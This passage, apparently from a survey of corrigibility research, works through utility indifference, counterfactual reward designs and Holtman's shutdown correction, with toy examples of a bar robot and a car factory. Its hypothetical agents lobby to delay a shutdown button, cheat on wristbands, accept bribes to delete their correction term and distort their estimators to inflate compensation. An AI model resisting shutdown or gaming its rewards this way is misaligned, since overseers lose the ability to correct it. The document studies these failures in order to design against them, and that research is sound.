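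where E averages over those possible histories. The last term is the average of what the agent will expect from R′ at time t + 1. That average has to equal what it expects from R′ now. If an agent thinks its estimate tomorrow will be either 4 or 8, with equal probability, its estimate today should be 6. The first and last terms therefore cancel, which leaves

E[V*(R, h)].

This is the value of R to an agent that follows π_A until t + 1 and then switches to the best policy for R. To maximize it, the agent must act optimally for R until the change. The expression no longer depends on R′, so the agent has no reason to prepare for its new goal.

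As in the press-time formula, each history h keeps its own value V*(R, h), so the agent gains nothing by managing the news. Theorem 17 assumes that the change comes at a fixed time, but an agent that could block or trigger the change from a given history would gain nothing by doing so, because it expects V*(R, h) either way.

The robot's reward changes from R, the door reward, to R′, the bar reward, between its two decisions. The compensation depends on the state of the world once the person has left the door.

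| After the door | R_a | R_d the robot expects | Compensation | R_d + compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband, no penalty | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| No wristband, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wristband, penalty | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| No wristband, penalty | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last column always equals R_a. The compensation is never positive here, so it in effect deducts the reward for a drink before the robot sells it. Giving everyone a wristband is now worth −1/200 and judging by appearance is worth −1/300, so the robot judges by appearance. At the bar, the deduction has already been made and serving someone with a wristband still earns 1, so the robot serves them. It still serves minors who look old enough, because the compensation makes the robot follow R_a but doesn't make it better at guessing ages.

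Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows how its world works. If its beliefs are wrong, they say, the designers must calculate everything from those beliefs and not from the truth. The cancellation in the proof depends on this, since it compares two of the agent's own expectations. Giving a wristband to a young-looking person lowers the robot's reward at the door by an extra 1/300 and raises the chance of a sale by 297/300. If the designers' model values a wristband at 0.99 while the robot expects to earn 1 from it, the robot keeps the difference of 0.01 on each wristband, about three times what it needs to start cheating again. Undervaluing a wristband by more than 1/297, about a third of one percent, would be enough.

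### A payment with nothing to protect it

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that R′ + C is only a "pseudo-reward" and is not stable, because an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They do not elaborate, but the proof suggests the reason. If the agent changes itself so that it will later get more or less reward from R′, the second term of C subtracts correspondingly more or less. Before the change of goal, the agent's expected score is therefore the same in every case, so it has no reason to keep the mechanism that makes it switch goals properly.

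They suggest multiplying the second term by 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. The terms in R′ then no longer cancel completely, and before the change the agent expects

V*(R, h) + ε × V(R′, π_A, h).

This gives the agent a small stake in doing well at its new goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect this to make C more stable, and think the agent would probably still behave as described in Theorem 17.

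The robot stays honest only if the stake ε is below 1/297, the same threshold as for errors in the estimate. With ε at 0.01, for example, judging by appearance is worth −1/300 + 0.01 × 1/2, or about 0.0017. Giving everyone a wristband is worth −1/200 + 0.01 × 199/200, or about 0.0050, so the robot goes back to cheating. In general, the safe range depends on how much R′ the agent can gain for each unit of R it gives up. Designers who don't fully understand the reward may not know this figure, yet indifference methods were supposed to work without such understanding, which was part of their appeal.

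*Corrigibility Transformation* breaks the tie in a way that avoids this problem. In its design, each action includes a choice to accept or refuse any goal update that people send during the action. The agent's reward for an action is the value it predicts the action would have if it refused updates, plus a fixed bonus δ if it chooses to accept them. The bonus is the same for every ordinary action, so it doesn't favor one over another. The agent receives the bonus whether or not anyone sends an update, so it has no reason to provoke one.

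In exchange, the agent has to be myopic, choosing each action only for the reward attached to it, though that reward can still be based on predictions about the distant future. The design also does not discourage the agent from preventing updates when it can do so without losing reward, so the designers have to ensure that disrupting the update channel reduces the agent's reward at least slightly.

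### The indifferent agent of 2015

In *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (February 2017), Armstrong noted that one expression covers all the earlier indifference results. When designers move an agent from reward R0 and policy π0 to reward R1 and policy π1, they should give it a compensatory reward of V(R0|π0) − V(R1|π1), its expected value under the old reward and policy minus its expected value under the new ones. The expression also covers a change of policy alone, which matters for some learning algorithms.

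Two years earlier, Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) had worked out a detailed version for agents that learn their values from people. In his example, an agent assigns a probability of one half to each of two possibilities, that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It has the resources to either bake one cake or kill three people. It can ask its programmers which is right, and it already knows that they would say cake. If it asks, it will value only cake and will score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will go on valuing both equally, kill three people and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

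Armstrong first stated conditions under which an agent with uncertain values would have no such motive, but it was unclear how anyone could build an agent that met them. He then turned to what he called a more "rough and ready" model. The agent starts with a utility function u. When it receives a signal to adopt another function v, its score becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + a constant,

where u→v means that the signal gets through and u→u means that a random device has blocked it for good, which almost never happens. The two expectations make up the same compensation that Armstrong gave in 2016 for a press that may fail.

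With this rule, asking does not lower the cake-or-death agent's expected reward. Once it hears the answer, it expects 1 from its new goal. The correction subtracts that 1 and adds the 1.5 it would have expected from its old, undecided values. The total is 1.5, the same as if it had not asked. Since the two correction terms are now fixed, the agent bakes the cake.

Armstrong proved that the agent maximises u until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof requires that the utilities are bounded, or at least that the agent can only produce bounded amounts of them. One step in it shows that the coming change has little effect on the agent's plans. Suppose the agent can raise u by 3 now, or wait and raise it by 5 tomorrow, but knows that its goal will change tonight. It waits, and tomorrow it no longer cares about u and doesn't raise it. But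 the agent still receives 5 from the third term, because it would have achieved that if its goal had stayed the same.

The 2017 formula has the same effect, since V*(R, h) also counts the best continuation for R, which the agent will never carry out. People who intend to change an agent's goal may therefore find that it has put off useful work until after the change, when it will no longer have a reason to do it. The agent will also give up any amount of what it will value later for a slight gain now. Armstrong called this a feature that indifference requires, but accepted that it might be undesirable.

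The two versions differ mainly in how they obtain the value of the old goal. In 2015 it came from a world in which a physical device had blocked the signal. In 2017 the agent works out directly what the best policy for R would achieve from the history it has reached. This removes the need for the device, but the agent has to evaluate a policy that its own design rules out.

Holtman credits Armstrong's 2015 paper with the insight that the agent can calculate the balancing amount itself when people press the button. He uses the car factory to show why this helps. Designers could try to stop the lobbying by raising the value of electric cars built after the press. If that value is exactly 2, the same as a petrol car's before the press, the agent does not lobby. At 1.5 it lobbies five times to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbies twice to bring the press forward. Designers would have to set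 the right value from the start, as with the earlier fixed payoff, because leaving the choice until the press would give the agent a reason to lobby over the value.

Compensation also removes an agent's incentive to learn its values. *Learning values versus indifference* compares an indifferent agent with one that is uncertain about its values and learns them in the ordinary way. Suppose the second agent would score 10 if it learned that u was right and 6 if it learned that v was right, and thinks each equally likely. It expects 8 if it finds out and less if it has to act without knowing, so it wants to protect the learning process. But it would also like the answer to be u, which gives it a reason to influence the process towards u. Compensation removes that reason by making both answers worth the same. It also makes finding out worth no more than not finding out, so the agent stops caring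 whether the process survives. The post considers using compensation only to equalize the 10 and the 6, which might preserve the desire to learn, but reports that the idea has many problems and does not yet work.

### What a default policy would have led to

A designer can avoid compensation by making the agent's reward depend on an unriggable event. An event is unriggable if its expected probability, from any history, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A fair coin toss is unriggable if the agent cannot touch the coin, while whether a person has a wristband is riggable because the robot hands out the wristbands.

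The first such method is the policy counterfactual. It replaces a riggable event X with another event, Y, which is that X would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy π0 from the start. The agent estimates the probability of Y from its history h:

P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(X | s, π0).

The sum runs over the states s in which the world might have begun. For each one, the agent multiplies how likely that beginning is, given what it has seen, by the chance that X would have followed under the default policy. The agent's reward is then a mixture of two rewards, R0 and R1:

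P(Y | h) × R0 + (1 − P(Y | h)) × R1.

Y is unriggable (Theorem 7) because one factor concerns how the world began and the other concerns a policy the agent is not following, so nothing the agent does later can affect either. The agent can still learn about Y. If the robot asks for ID from a person who looks old enough, its probability that the person is an adult goes from 2/3 to 1 two times out of three and to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 2/3.

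For the robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke take "always ask for ID" as the default policy. A robot that followed this policy would score −1 on average, but the policy is used only to define Y. If the robot always asked for ID, all adults and no minors would have wristbands, so Y is the event that the person is an adult. A drink is now worth 2p − 1 to the robot, where p is its probability that the person is an adult. For someone who looks old enough, the drink is worth 1/3. Giving a wristband to a minor does not change whether they are an adult, so the robot no longer gains from it. The robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough and later serves those it believes to be adults.

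The drawback is that the wristband no longer controls the robot at the bar. If a manager takes the wristband away from an adult who has had too much to drink, the robot still believes she is an adult, so it still earns a reward by serving her.

A shutdown button would have the same problem. If the default policy is to do nothing, the agent's goal depends on whether people would have pressed the button had it done nothing. They might well press the button because of what the agent actually did, but that press would not change its goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is useless to people who want X to give them real control over the agent.

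Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, extended the method to any process by which an agent learns its reward. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that reward. If the agent is told instead to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. The instruction becomes safe again if it refers to the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

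They tested this on a small grid where an agent can ask either of its parents whether it should become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money is worth 10 to a banker, collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. In one version the agent knows that both parents would say doctor. An ordinary learning agent never asks, so it remains officially undecided. It takes the money and credits itself with 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, although by the correct standard it has earned −0.1. The counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to ask the mother, already knows what she would say, so it goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

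In another version, the agent knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The ordinary agent walks to the mother to ask even though it already knows her answer, and earns 9.5, while the counterfactual agent goes directly to the money and earns 9.9.

This good behaviour requires the designers to settle the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, but a shutdown button is useful because people can decide to press it while the agent is running.

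### Stand-ins for the event

The second method, the causal counterfactual, leaves the real event in charge. Suppose the agent should pursue R1 if X happens and R0 if it does not. The designers choose two unriggable events, Y1 as a stand-in for X and Y0 as a stand-in for X not happening, and the agent maximises

I(Y0) × R0 + I(Y1) × R1,

where I(Y) is 1 if the event Y happened and 0 if it did not, or its probability if the agent cannot tell. The stand-ins have to meet three further conditions:

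- At every point, Y1 is no more likely than X would be if the agent did its best to prevent X. Similarly, Y0 is no more likely than the absence of X would be if the agent did its best to bring X about.
- Y1 is statistically independent of R1, and Y0 is independent of R0.
- The agent can never rule out both stand-ins.

Once X is certain, the first condition rules out Y0, so only the term with R1 remains. By the second condition, the expected value of that term is the probability of Y1 multiplied by the expected value of R1. The third condition makes this probability greater than zero, and the agent cannot change it because Y1 is unriggable. The agent therefore maximises R1. If it is certain that X will not happen, it maximises R0 by the same reasoning. This is Theorem 11 of the paper.

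In the robot's case, the stand-in for having a wristband is that one of the occasional human checks has found the person's ID valid. The stand-in for having no wristband is that a check has found no valid ID. Serving a drink earns 1 in the first case, −1 in the second, and nothing if no human has checked the person's ID.

The robot then has no reason to cheat at the door. The drink counts only if a human checks the person's ID, and in that case the person ends up with the correct wristband whatever the robot did. For someone who looks old enough, the expected reward from the bar is 2/300 whether the robot gives a wristband, refuses one or asks for ID. Only the door reward differs, so the robot judges by appearance. At the bar, someone who looked old enough and still has the wristband has a 2/299 chance of being an adult whose ID was checked and no chance of being a minor whose ID was checked.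 The robot serves this person, and it serves nobody without a wristband.

The expected totals per person under each design, calculated from the model, are as follows.

| Reward design | Judging by appearance | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of R_a and R_d | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| Compensation | −0.0033 | −0.0050 |
| Policy counterfactual | 0.1667 | 0.1633 |
| Causal counterfactual | 0.0017 | 0 |

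All three repairs make judging by appearance the better choice, but by no more than 0.0034. They stop the robot from gaining at the bar by cheating at the door, so only the small risk of a fine discourages cheating. Without that fine in R_a, the repaired robots would have no reason to judge anyone correctly at the door, except that under the policy counterfactual a human correction can still reveal a person's age.

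Suitable stand-ins may be hard to find. In the model, a human check that finds no mistake leaves no trace, so the robot can never be sure that nobody checked. If it could watch the checks, for most people it would know that no check had taken place. Both stand-ins would then have probability zero, and the robot would not care whom it served.

Even without this problem, the rewards are very small. If the robot lost 0.01 in reward for each drink it poured, it would stop serving almost everyone, because a drink for a typical wristband wearer is worth only 2/299, or about 0.007. Designers could multiply the bar reward by 100 if they knew how often humans checked.

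The stand-ins also have to account for everything people might do to the real event. If a manager can take wristbands away from adults after a check, a valid checked ID no longer guarantees a wristband, so the first condition fails and the designers need a different stand-in.

An example in the 2020 paper shows why unriggable events are not enough without the independence condition. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. It normally gets a reward for winning, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins. The chance that its reward will favour white is one half either way, so this event is unriggable. But the agent swaps the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The swap links the reward to the side the agent plays, which the independence condition would exclude.

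A related method dispenses with stand-in events altogether. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call it causal indifference and credit it to a 2016 proposal by Taylor. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(no shutdown instruction)] + E[R_S | do(shutdown instruction)],

where "do" again means that someone sets the instruction from outside. The agent prepares for both instructions and ignores any influence that it might have on which one arrives. It needs no compensation, because it never compares the value of the two cases in order to make one of them more likely.

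Carey and Everitt set out the conditions under which each method produces an agent that people can safely shut down. With the conditional compensation of 2015, the agent must still be able to obey after whatever it chose to do first. With causal indifference, it is enough that the agent had some way to stay able to obey, because its score then gives it a reason to take that option. Both results also assume that an agent indifferent to the instruction will leave people well enough informed to give the right one, though neither method gives the agent a reason to do so.

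## Holtman's correction function and its proof

Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensated agent has no reason to keep its compensation, since it would expect the same reward after deleting it. An agent able to rewrite its own software might therefore remove the part of its goals that makes it safe to correct. Holtman wanted an agent that would protect this part itself. His correction is a form of press-time compensation, but in his model the reward function is part of the world, and the agent, people or an accident can change it.

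### A reward function inside the world

Many models of rational agents leave the reward function outside the world, where it scores events and cannot be changed by them. Holtman calls an agent in such a model "Platonic". However intelligent the agent is, it makes no effort to protect its goal, because nothing can threaten that goal.

In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, the agent cannot lose its goal, since it chooses its second action by the same U whatever it did first. They proved that the agent would not give up any U_N to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and they took this to cover an agent that rewrites its own source code. Holtman attributes part of this result to the model, because an agent that cannot lose its goal will never act to defend it.

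Holtman instead divides each state of the world into two parts. The first, r, is the reward function in the agent's computing core, and the second, x, is everything else. He writes the whole state as rx and the state one step later as sy. If nothing has touched the core in between, s is the same function as r. The agent uses whatever function it finds in its core, and gives each possible action a the score

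Σ p(rx, a, sy) × [r(rx, sy) + γ × V(r, sy)].

The sum runs over all the states sy that might come next, and p(rx, a, sy) is the probability that action a leads to that state. The brackets contain the reward for the coming step and the value of everything after it, multiplied by the discount γ, which is 0.9 in the car factory.

V takes two arguments. The first is the function used to count rewards, and the second is the state, which includes the function that will drive the agent's behaviour. V(r, sy) is therefore the total reward that r assigns to the future actions of a successor running on s. The agent uses its current reward function to value the actions it expects its successor to take under the next one.

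*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) had already shown that a stable agent must both foresee how modifying itself will change its behavior and judge the result by its present utility function. In its example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug. Typing a certain command sets its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board. An agent that judges future success by whatever utility function it will have then should type the command. One that uses its present function but does not foresee how the command will change its play has no reason to avoid typing it. Only an agent that uses its present function and foresees the change will leave the command alone, because its successor would stop trying to win.

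Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this last kind of agent preserves its goal, even if the agent can make any change to itself at any time. But the agent may still make changes that do not affect its behaviour, as Holtman also found in his simulations. At step 3, he let a corrected agent change the value that R_N gives to an electric car, while building as many petrol cars as usual. The agent was indifferent to a new value of 0.5 or 1.5, because petrol cars were worth 2 and it would still build them. It refused values of 2, 2.5 and 3, which could have led its successor to build electric cars instead.

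### Three phases and one payment

The corrected agent has a single reward function, R, which contains both goals. The button's state at the start of each step determines how R scores that step.

| Button at the start of the step | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| Not pressed | R_N′ |
| Just pressed | R_S + f_c |
| Pressed earlier | R_S |

R_N′ is the normal goal R_N plus an optional safety term. The safety term matters for keeping the agent able to shut down, but the proof works without it, so R_N′ can be read here as plain R_N. The "just pressed" phase lasts for one step, so the agent receives the compensation once. Its amount is

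f_c(rx) = V(R_N′, R_N′x) − V(R_S, R_S x).

Both terms start from the same x, the world just after the button press, and differ only in what the agent's core contains. The first is the utility that an agent with only the normal goal would go on to obtain, measured by that goal, and the second is the equivalent for an agent with only the shutdown goal, measured by the shutdown goal.

In the car factory, people press the button at the end of step 6, which leaves 19 of the 25 steps. An agent with only R_N would ignore the press and build 10 petrol cars in each remaining step, for a reward of 20 a step, or 173.0 in total after discounting. An agent with only R_S would build 10 electric cars in each step, for a discounted total of 86.5. The corrected agent receives the difference, 86.5, as compensation and earns another 86.5 from its electric cars. Its total from the press onwards is therefore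 173.0, the same as if it had kept building petrol cars.

Holtman arrived at f_c by trying different corrections in his simulator. He developed the simulator, the model and the proof together, and used each to find mistakes in the others.

### Three conditions

The proof compares three agents, with R, R_N′ and R_S in their cores, and it requires three conditions:

- C1: Each of the three agents always chooses an action that is certain to leave its reward function unchanged.
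- C2: The rewards do not depend on which of the three functions is in the agent's core. A petrol car built by an R agent scores the same as one built by an R_S agent.
- C3: The rest of the world does not react to which of the three functions is in the core. It can react to anything the agent does, but the same action has the same consequences for all three agents.

C1 constrains the world as well as the agent. If a fault threatens to scramble the core, the agent must be able to prevent it, and doing so must be its best option. C2 is easy to satisfy, because a designer can write reward functions that count cars and ignore the core. C3 would fail if somebody built a device that read the agent's reward function and behaved differently depending on what it found. The corrected agent could itself benefit from such a device through a form of self-sabotage, which led Holtman to design an improved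 function.

Everitt and colleagues rely on an assumption they call modification independence, which is much like C2 and C3. Under this assumption, neither the agent's utilities nor its predictions about the world may depend on how it has modified itself. They describe the part about predictions as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

Holtman also needs a rule for breaking ties. Otherwise his agent might replace its reward function with an equivalent one, as in the simulation with the electric cars, and the proof would have to track every such replacement. Among equally good actions, the agent therefore picks one that leaves the function unchanged. If several remain, it picks by a fixed rule, for instance the shortest command and then the first in alphabetical order. Two agents that make the same calculation will then always choose the same action.

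### The proof

The proof starts after the press and works backwards.

Suppose people pressed the button some time ago. To choose its next action, the agent works through a tree of possible futures with their probabilities and rewards. By C1, the agent will not change its own reward function, so Holtman can remove every branch in which a different function ends up in the core. The button stays pressed in all the remaining branches, so every reward in them comes from R_S.

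An agent with only R_S would work through almost the same tree. The one difference is that its core contains R_S, where the corrected agent's core contains R. By C3, swapping one for the other changes none of the probabilities, and by C2 it changes none of the rewards. Both agents therefore face the same calculation, choose the same action and expect the same total:

V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x).

In the step that begins just after people have pressed the button, the agent's reward includes f_c, but the amount is already fixed and cannot affect its choice. The agent also earns R_S for this step and, by the previous result, behaves like an R_S agent in all later steps. Using C2 and C3 again for this step, Holtman concludes that the agent switches to the shutdown goal at once.

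The payment does affect the total that the agent expects, though:

V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x) + f_c(rx)

= V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R_N′, R_N′x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

= V(R_N′, R_N′x).

When the button is pressed, the corrected agent therefore expects the same utility that an agent with only the normal goal would expect from the same state.

The last part of the proof covers the time before the button press. Holtman writes out the agent's tree of futures again, but cuts each branch where people press the button. Every reward before the cut comes from R_N′. At the cut, the line just derived lets him replace the corrected agent's expected total with V(R_N′, R_N′x). He then replaces R with R_N′ in the core, using C3 for the probabilities and C2 for the rewards. The result is the tree of an agent with only the normal goal, so the two agents choose the same actions until the button is pressed.

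This order matters because each part uses the one before it. The agent's behaviour before the press depends on how much it values a press, which depends on what it will do afterwards.

Holtman suspects that C2 and C3 are mostly products of his notation, and his improved function does without them. He says some version of C1 seems unavoidable. A later paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), gives a more compact proof for an agent whose users can replace its reward function through an input terminal. As long as the terminal works properly, the agent always takes the action that an agent built with its current reward function would take. The proof is more compact partly because it does not deal with preserving the outer function that contains the compensation.

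### What happens to the lobbying

Without a correction, the factory agent lobbies for delay at all fifteen non-zero lobbying powers that Holtman reports, from 0.1 to 5. At a power of 0.1, it lobbies once, in step 6, and gains one more step of petrol production. At 1.5 and above, people never press the button during the life of the factory. With f_c, the agent does not lobby at any of the five powers Holtman tried, from 0.2 to 5. It builds petrol cars for six steps, people press the button, and it then builds electric cars. In the later paper, the more general version of the correction also suppresses all lobbying in the same factory, at eight settings from 0 to 5.

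The agent's choice in step 6 shows why. Suppose the agent's lobbying power is 1, so lobbying once would delay the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 7. The table gives its expected reward from step 6 onwards, assuming it does not lobby again.

| Agent | Build 10 petrol cars | Build 9 and lobby for delay |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.8 | 104.8 |
| With f_c | 175.7 | 173.7 |

An uncorrected agent that lobbies gives up one petrol car, worth 2, and gets another step at 20 instead of 10. For a corrected agent, the future is worth 173.0 at the start of step 7 whether or not people have pressed the button by then, so lobbying only loses it the car.

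The simulations check the algebra more than they provide separate evidence. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly and the factory satisfies the three conditions, so the proof already implies the result. Holtman would like someone to rebuild the simulator from scratch to make sure it does not share a mistake with the proof.

The proof shows that a corrected agent lobbies only when an agent with the normal goal alone would, which doesn't rule out lobbying altogether. In this factory, an agent with the normal goal alone has no motive to lobby, because a press changes neither its goal nor its machinery. Holtman later described a factory where people sabotage the petrol car machinery if production continues after they have changed the agent's goal. In that factory, the corrected agent does lobby at some levels of lobbying power.

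For similar reasons, the equivalence establishes only two of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues listed: the agent shuts down when people press the button, and it otherwise pursues its normal goal. Whether the agent leaves the button alone also depends on the side effects of pressing or disabling it.

### Why the agent keeps its shutdown goal

The new model matters for the fourth requirement, which includes passing the shutdown behaviour on to successors. Before the press, the corrected agent acts as if it cared only about R_N. Holtman proves that it will still protect R_S, the part of its reward function that it is not yet using, provided that there is some chance of a press.

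Holtman compares two actions that have the same effects on the world, except that one also replaces R_S with a corrupted version, R_S*. The corruption has to be material, meaning that the successor would behave differently after a press and score lower on the original R_S. He assumes that this successor is otherwise sound, so it pursues the normal goal until the press and the corrupted shutdown goal afterwards. The two actions therefore lead to the same results up to the press.

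The agent counts what follows by its present function, R, which still contains the original R_S. If it has left R_S intact, its expected total at the press is

V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R_N′, R_N′x) − V(R_S, R_S x).

If it has corrupted R_S, the total is

V(R_S, R_S*x) + V(R_N′, R_N′x) − V(R_S, R_S x).

Only the first term differs. It stands for what the successor will actually achieve after the press, measured by the original R_S. The last term stands for what an agent with an intact R_S would have achieved from the same state. A corrupted successor achieves less, and the formula does not compensate for the shortfall.

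Suppose the agent could change R_S so that a petrol car built after the press scored 2 instead of −2. Its successor would keep building 10 petrol cars a step. Under the original R_S, these cars score −20 a step, or −173.0 in total after discounting. The value at the press would be −173.0 + 173.0 − 86.5 = −86.5, whereas with R_S intact it is 173.0. In Holtman's simulations, the agent refused to raise the score to 2, 1.5 or 1. It was indifferent to raising it to 0.5, because its successor would still have preferred electric cars, which score 1.

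Holtman's design differs from the earlier ones in its subtracted term. In the 2015 formula and in Armstrong and O'Rourke's, the subtracted amount falls when the agent's own prospects under its new goal fall. Holtman subtracts what a true R_S agent would earn, and damage to the agent's goal does not change that amount.

Damage to the rest of the world does affect it. If the agent builds a machine that ignores shutdown commands, a true R_S agent in the same state would face that machine too. Both R_S terms then fall by the same amount and cancel, just as they did in 2015, which is why Holtman adds the safety term. So he seems right to blame the Platonic model for only part of the earlier failure. His own model gives the agent a reason to preserve its shutdown goal, but that reason does not automatically extend to everything the agent builds.

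The agent's reason to keep R_S may also be weak. The loss from corrupting R_S counts only in futures where people press the button. In the example, the loss is 259.5 at the time of the press, or about 170 when discounted back to step 3. If there were only a 1% chance that people would press the button at the end of step 6, and they otherwise never pressed it, the expected loss would be 1.7, less than the value of one petrol car. The proof shows that the agent strictly prefers to keep R_S when the two actions are otherwise equal, but not that it will give up much to do so.

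All this assumes that the agent has the reward function its designers wrote. When Holtman announced his work in 2019 in a LessWrong post, *New paper*, a commenter objected that a system trained with machine learning to score well on a corrected reward function might not end up with that function as its goal. Holtman agreed that training could lose some of the correction. He would prefer to add the correction after training, but he did not know whether anyone could do this for a neural network.

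The commenter also worried that a trained system might find a way to disable a correction added afterwards. Holtman replied that the agent might know how to disable it and still not do so, because the correction gives the agent an incentive to preserve it. This answer holds for the kind of agent in his model, but it does not help with a network whose goals nobody can read, since designers would not know where to put the correction.

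### The price of removing the correction

C1 requires that the agent's best choice is always to keep its reward function. To test what happens when this condition fails, Holtman adds a creature he calls the Bribal Cat to the factory. Just before step 3, the Cat offers the agent some extra petrol cars for replacing f_c with zero. If it accepts, the agent keeps both goals but no longer receives compensation for a press.

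At the usual lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refuses a bribe of 4 petrol cars and accepts a bribe of 6. After the agent accepts, its successor is an ordinary uncorrected agent and lobbies to delay the button press.

A small bribe is enough because the agent's indifference to the button makes it nearly indifferent to whether its successor is indifferent too. The agent evaluates the successor by its present function, which contains f_c, so a later press is worth the same to it as an earlier one. The successor's work against the people who want to press the button therefore matters to the agent only because the successor will give up petrol cars in order to lobby. For example, seven rounds of lobbying, starting in the next step, would lose 9.4 in reward after discounting. That is the value of 4.7 petrol cars, which lies between the bribe that the agent refused and the one it accepted.

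The prospect of a bribe can also disturb the agent's behaviour before the Cat arrives. With a lobbying power of 3 and a bribe of 6 cars, the agent lobbies once in step 2, which brings the button press forward to the end of step 3. It accepts the bribe during step 3, and people press the button before the agent's successor can lobby. The agent loses one car and gains six. At a power of 1.5, it does the same with two rounds of lobbying. In both cases the agent lobbies while f_c is still in place, which the proof would rule out if C1 held.

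Holtman finds it encouraging that an agent expecting to lose its reward function tries to make sure that its successor will still perform well according to the original one. In the simulation, the agent does this by lobbying the people in charge of the button. Holtman leaves open whether a clever attacker could exploit this tendency.

An obvious remedy is to penalize changes to the reward function. Holtman subtracts 10,000 from the agent's reward in any step that changes the function in its core. The agent now refuses a bribe of 5,004 petrol cars and accepts one of 5,006. Since a petrol car is worth 2, the penalty equals 5,000 cars, and the bribe needed has risen by exactly that number. A larger penalty would raise it further, but a large enough bribe would still succeed. Holtman also imagines an Unstoppable Weasel that gets into the core and chews through the wiring whatever the agent does,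 and no correction could survive that.

A very large penalty may lead the agent to divert much of its production into guarding against remote dangers, such as a meteorite hitting its core. It also makes the agent easy to extort. Holtman considers an attacker who threatens to alter the reward function unless the agent hands over two petrol cars. The two cars are worth 4, so with a penalty of 10,000 the agent should hand them over whenever it thinks the attacker's chance of success is above 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

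## How an agent could inflate its own compensation

The Bribal Cat has to offer the agent something before the agent will tamper with its compensation, but an agent may also inflate its compensation without outside help. The compensation is the agent's estimate of what it would have achieved under its normal goal, minus its estimate of what it will achieve under its shutdown goal, so the agent gets more if it can raise the first estimate or lower the second. Armstrong described in 2016 how an agent could do this by changing the way it makes estimates. Holtman later found that an agent with accurate estimates could do it too, by building a device that harms only a hypothetical version of the agent.

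### Changing the estimator

An agent's estimator is the part that assigns probabilities and expected values. Armstrong argued in *Double indifference is better indifference* that compensation makes the agent indifferent to a change of goal, but not to a change in the estimator that will calculate the compensation. If the agent knows its goal will change, it gains by switching to an estimator that is optimistic about the old goal and pessimistic about the new one. The agent can't distort its estimator too badly, because it will have to rely on the estimator afterwards. But any real estimator is an approximation, so Armstrong thought it plausible that an agent might change its own.

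A follow-up post, *example of double indifference*, considers an agent whose goal will change from its normal one, U_N, which is worth 1 if a coin lands heads, to U_S, which is worth 1 if it lands tails. The agent thinks the coin is fair. Before its goal changes, it can switch to an estimator that is certain of heads.

If the agent keeps its estimator, it will value both goals at 0.5 when the change comes, so its compensation is 0 and it expects a total of 0.5. If it switches to the new estimator, it will value U_N at 1 and U_S at 0, so its compensation is 1. Switching doesn't affect the coin, so by its present estimate the agent still expects 0.5 from the coin, which brings its expected total to 1.5.

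This can work even when the agent still has a decision to make. The post shows this by adding a bet that the agent can accept or decline after its goal has changed. Suppose the bet costs 1 and pays 3 on tails, and winnings count equally under both goals. An agent that thinks the coin is fair accepts, gains 0.5 on average and expects a total of 1. An agent that is certain of heads declines and misses this gain, but the switch is still worth 1.5. The agent is therefore willing to make worse decisions later in return for the higher compensation.

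### Compensating for a change of estimator

Armstrong's solution was double indifference, which applies the idea of compensation a second time, to changes of estimator. Cancelling every effect of such a change would go too far, because the agent would then have no reason to adopt a more accurate estimator. Armstrong wanted to cancel only the effect on compensation. When the agent changes its estimator, it receives a correction, D, with three parts:

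- minus the compensation for changes of goal that it expects to receive later;
- minus any later corrections of type D that it expects to receive;
- plus what the later compensation would be if the present estimator calculated it.

The agent calculates all three parts with the estimator it is about to give up. The third part still accounts for the switch, because the agent uses its current estimator to predict how well it would do under each goal if it acted on the new estimator.

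The table adds a third estimator to the coin example, a forecaster that examines the coin and is then certain how it will land. It always predicts heads if the coin is going to land heads, but predicts tails only four times out of five if the coin is going to land tails. All the figures are averages according to the agent's present estimator.

| Estimator | Coin and bet | Compensation | D | Total without D | Total with D |
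|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present one (fair coin) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Certain of heads | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Forecaster | 1.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The forecaster predicts tails 40% of the time and is always right when it does, so the bet adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. It also predicts heads too often, which is worth 0.2 in compensation. Without D, the agent values the forecaster no more than an estimator that has learned nothing about the coin. With D, it adopts the forecaster only because it is accurate, and rejects the estimator that is certain of heads. The follow-up post likewise describes an agent that switches to a better but biased estimator.

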